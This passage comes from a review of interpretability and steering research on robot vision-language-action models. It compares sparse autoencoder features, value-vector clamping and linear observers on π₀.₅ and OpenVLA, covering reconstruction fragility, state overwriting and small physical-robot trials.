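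Ordinary SAEs did well when the researchers looked only at the first movement the model predicted. At the layer closest to the output, one SAE feature reproduced 98.2 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state at that token, and one block reproduced 99.7 percent. For edits to the image tokens, 36 SAE features reproduced 97.3 percent of the effect, and 20 blocks reproduced 84.6 percent.

The researchers also used a feature to change a robot's training data. They chose a block that is active when a robot fails to grasp an object and tries again. They trained π₀.₅ so that it did not learn from the moments when this block was most active, which removed 1.38 percent of the training signal. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds over 15 trials in the paper's table, but from 1.89 to 14.25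 seconds over five trials in its text. The increase is large either way, and the robot still completed every ordinary task. This use requires a feature that is active at the right moments, so a neuron chosen by its token list may not be a reliable substitute.

Ahmed and colleagues used named features to detect when a robot is about to fail. On π₀.₅, their detector had an AUROC of 0.991. A detector using the full internal state scored 0.988 and raised twice as many false alarms.

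### Why reconstructions break OpenVLA

In some robot models, even a small reconstruction error is enough to ruin the behavior. Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's internal state with the SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time. The robot failed every task unless they did this at the last layer, even though the SAEs explained 87 to 96 percent of the variation in the states. Jin and colleagues had nearly the same result with their own SAEs:

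| Location | Variation explained | Success with reconstruction | Normal success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 34.8% | 68.0% |
| π₀.₅ action expert, layer 5 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 96.4% |

Both groups blame OpenVLA's action tokens, because the model picks the highest-scoring bin for each of the seven numbers in a movement. If the bin for 0.4 has a logit of 5.0 and the bin for −0.4 has a logit of 4.9, an error that lowers the first by 0.2 reverses the movement. The model also takes each chosen token as input when it predicts the next, so one wrong choice can affect the rest. In Jin and colleagues' failed rollouts, the camera image stopped changing once the robot had almost stopped moving, so the model received no new visual input that could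 change its actions.

A model that outputs continuous numbers should be less fragile, since a small error usually changes the movement only slightly. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous output, supports this explanation. With reconstructions, it completed 80.1 percent of its tasks on average across all 32 layers, compared with 95.4 percent without them.

But action tokens can't be the only problem. When Grant and colleagues used SAEs that average the action tokens, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 7.3 percent and π₀.₅'s to 3.3 percent, although neither model outputs action tokens. The share of variation an SAE explains is also a poor guide to success, as the 99.9 percent at OpenVLA's layer 16 shows. Perhaps a few very large entries account for most of the variation. An SAE could then score well while losing small differences that determine the movement.

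Steering doesn't require replacing the state. Clamping a neuron doesn't replace it, and neither did the SAE edits described above. Swann and colleagues only added a feature's direction, and Jin and colleagues kept the part of the state that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The failure on OpenVLA is therefore a good reason not to treat an SAE as a complete description of the model, but it doesn't show that neurons are better for steering.

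### Does a concept come with a fixed position?

Steering by concept is useful only if it still works when objects move. Grant and colleagues argue that robot models store movements to fixed positions rather than concepts. They recorded a model's internal states during one task, such as putting a plush toy in a bowl. They then gave the robot a different scene and instruction, and overwrote the states in the last two layers of the action expert with the recorded ones.

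π₀.₅ followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6 percent of 1,968 simulated episodes. The effect was weaker in other models, at 52.1 percent for SmolVLA and 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5, a model for humanoid robots. On a physical UR10e arm, π₀.₅ switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The researchers then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there.

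This is weaker evidence about concepts than it seems, because overwriting the last layer's state at every action position removes almost all influence of the current camera image. In simulation, the model reproduced the recorded action exactly when the researchers also reused the recorded random noise, and they reused the noise on the physical arm too. A robot that repeats recorded commands must go to the old position. The experiment shows that the last layers contain a nearly finished movement, but it doesn't show that the model represents "plush toy" as a location.

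Other results suggest that π₀.₅ relies too much on familiar positions. In a separate benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite, moving the objects cut its success rate from 92–98 percent to 8–38 percent. But on the UR10e, the same policy reached for the displaced object when nobody interfered with its internal states, so it had not simply memorized one position.

A feature or neuron near the output that appears to represent an object may therefore steer the arm along a familiar path instead. Moving the object and repeating the test would show whether the effect follows the object or the path. The edits at the object's name passed this kind of test, since the researchers changed the positions in every trial.

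### Where in the model to steer

Grant and colleagues also found a way to choose the robot's goal without fixing its movement. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, π₀.₅ completed the intended task in only 12 of 150 episodes. They then calculated a direction by comparing states with and without the real instruction, and added it to an early layer of the model's language component. This raised the total to 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction and 6 for a random direction. At a nearby layer, a direction built from 32 SAE features gave 64 successes, compared with 74 for the original direction.

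Similar edits restored the goal in three other models but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same kind of language model as OpenVLA and no separate action expert. In π₀.₅, the edits worked at layers 2 and 5 but failed in an initial test at layers 9 and 13. Value vectors usually have the clearest token lists in late layers, so choosing vectors by how readable their lists are could favor the layers where changing the goal no longer works.

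The last layer of π₀.₅'s language model is an extreme case because the action expert doesn't use its output. Jin and colleagues left the layer out for that reason, and when Swann and colleagues steered it with random features, the arm's movement didn't change. Grant and colleagues sorted the layer's feed-forward neurons by the words they project onto and assigned 40.3 percent to motion verbs such as "pick" and "push", more than in the first layer. They interpreted the increase as a shift from seeing to acting. The neurons may have readable token lists, but clamping them can't affect the robot.

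Grant and colleagues' five word categories also cover 97 percent of the neurons in that layer. Stricter studies of language models found far fewer readable word lists, so probably many of these neurons got their label only because one category fitted slightly better than the others.

### Direct comparisons

Jin and colleagues tried both methods on the same physical robot, with π₀.₅ controlling one arm. The task was to approach either red or yellow chips. For the value-vector test, they used the neutral instruction "Approach the chips". They chose six vectors for each color by searching the projections for words such as "crimson" and "golden". They clamped the vectors at 10, the strength Häon and colleagues had used on a physical arm, and ran ten rollouts per condition.

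The arm didn't consistently move towards the matching color, and its behavior overlapped with the behavior seen with six random vectors. Changing the instruction worked better. The chosen vectors came from the language model, so some may have been in layers with little influence on the arm. A modest effect could also go undetected in ten rollouts, but ten are enough to rule out reliable control.

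The SAE test on the same robot had a different aim. The researchers scaled features in the action expert to see whether the arm still went to the chips of the color named in the instruction. Suppressing features in the last layer made the arm stop farther from the chips, so the features affect the movement, but the test doesn't show that they can select a color. Jin and colleagues say that reliable control of the target remains future work, so neither method succeeded at the task that would have allowed a fair comparison.

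A student report from UC Berkeley compared the two methods on OpenVLA. The robot succeeded in 1 of 108 steered episodes and in all 3 unsteered ones. This is enough to conclude that the steering did serious damage, but three unsteered episodes are too few to show how reliable the robot was without steering, since they are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37 percent. Because the steered robot nearly always failed, the results also give little information about whether its neurons have the meanings in their token lists. The steering may have been too strong, as with the constant activation of 20 in the CTRL-STEER experiments.

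The students compared only the directions of the value vectors and SAE features, and didn't run the robot with the SAE features. Similar directions can still affect the robot differently, especially if they act in different layers. The report is a useful warning about how easily clamping can break OpenVLA, but it provides no evidence that either method steers better.

### Linear observers

If the desired behavior is known in advance, there may be no need for either neurons or an SAE. The learned directions that did best in Buurmeijer and colleagues' comparisons with value vectors come from linear observers. For a state x, an observer predicts one property of the behavior, such as the height of the arm, as

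y = w·x + b

where w and b are learned from examples. If the prediction should be y* instead, the smallest change to the state that produces it is

(y* − y)w / ‖w‖²

Suppose w is (3, 4), the current prediction is 10 cm and the target is 15 cm. The change is 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8), which raises the prediction by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 cm.

An SAE can suggest features that nobody had thought to look for, whereas an observer needs labeled examples for each new behavior. An observer can also learn to rely on something that merely accompanies the behavior, so even if it predicts the behavior well, using it to control the behavior may not work.

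Buurmeijer and colleagues' comparisons all used π₀.₅, so they don't show whether observers can steer OpenVLA as well. Reading information from OpenVLA seems fairly easy. Swann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which linear models identified object positions and actions with over 90 percent accuracy at most layers. Changing OpenVLA's behavior may be harder, because a correction to the state doesn't affect the movement unless it is large enough to make the model choose a different action token.
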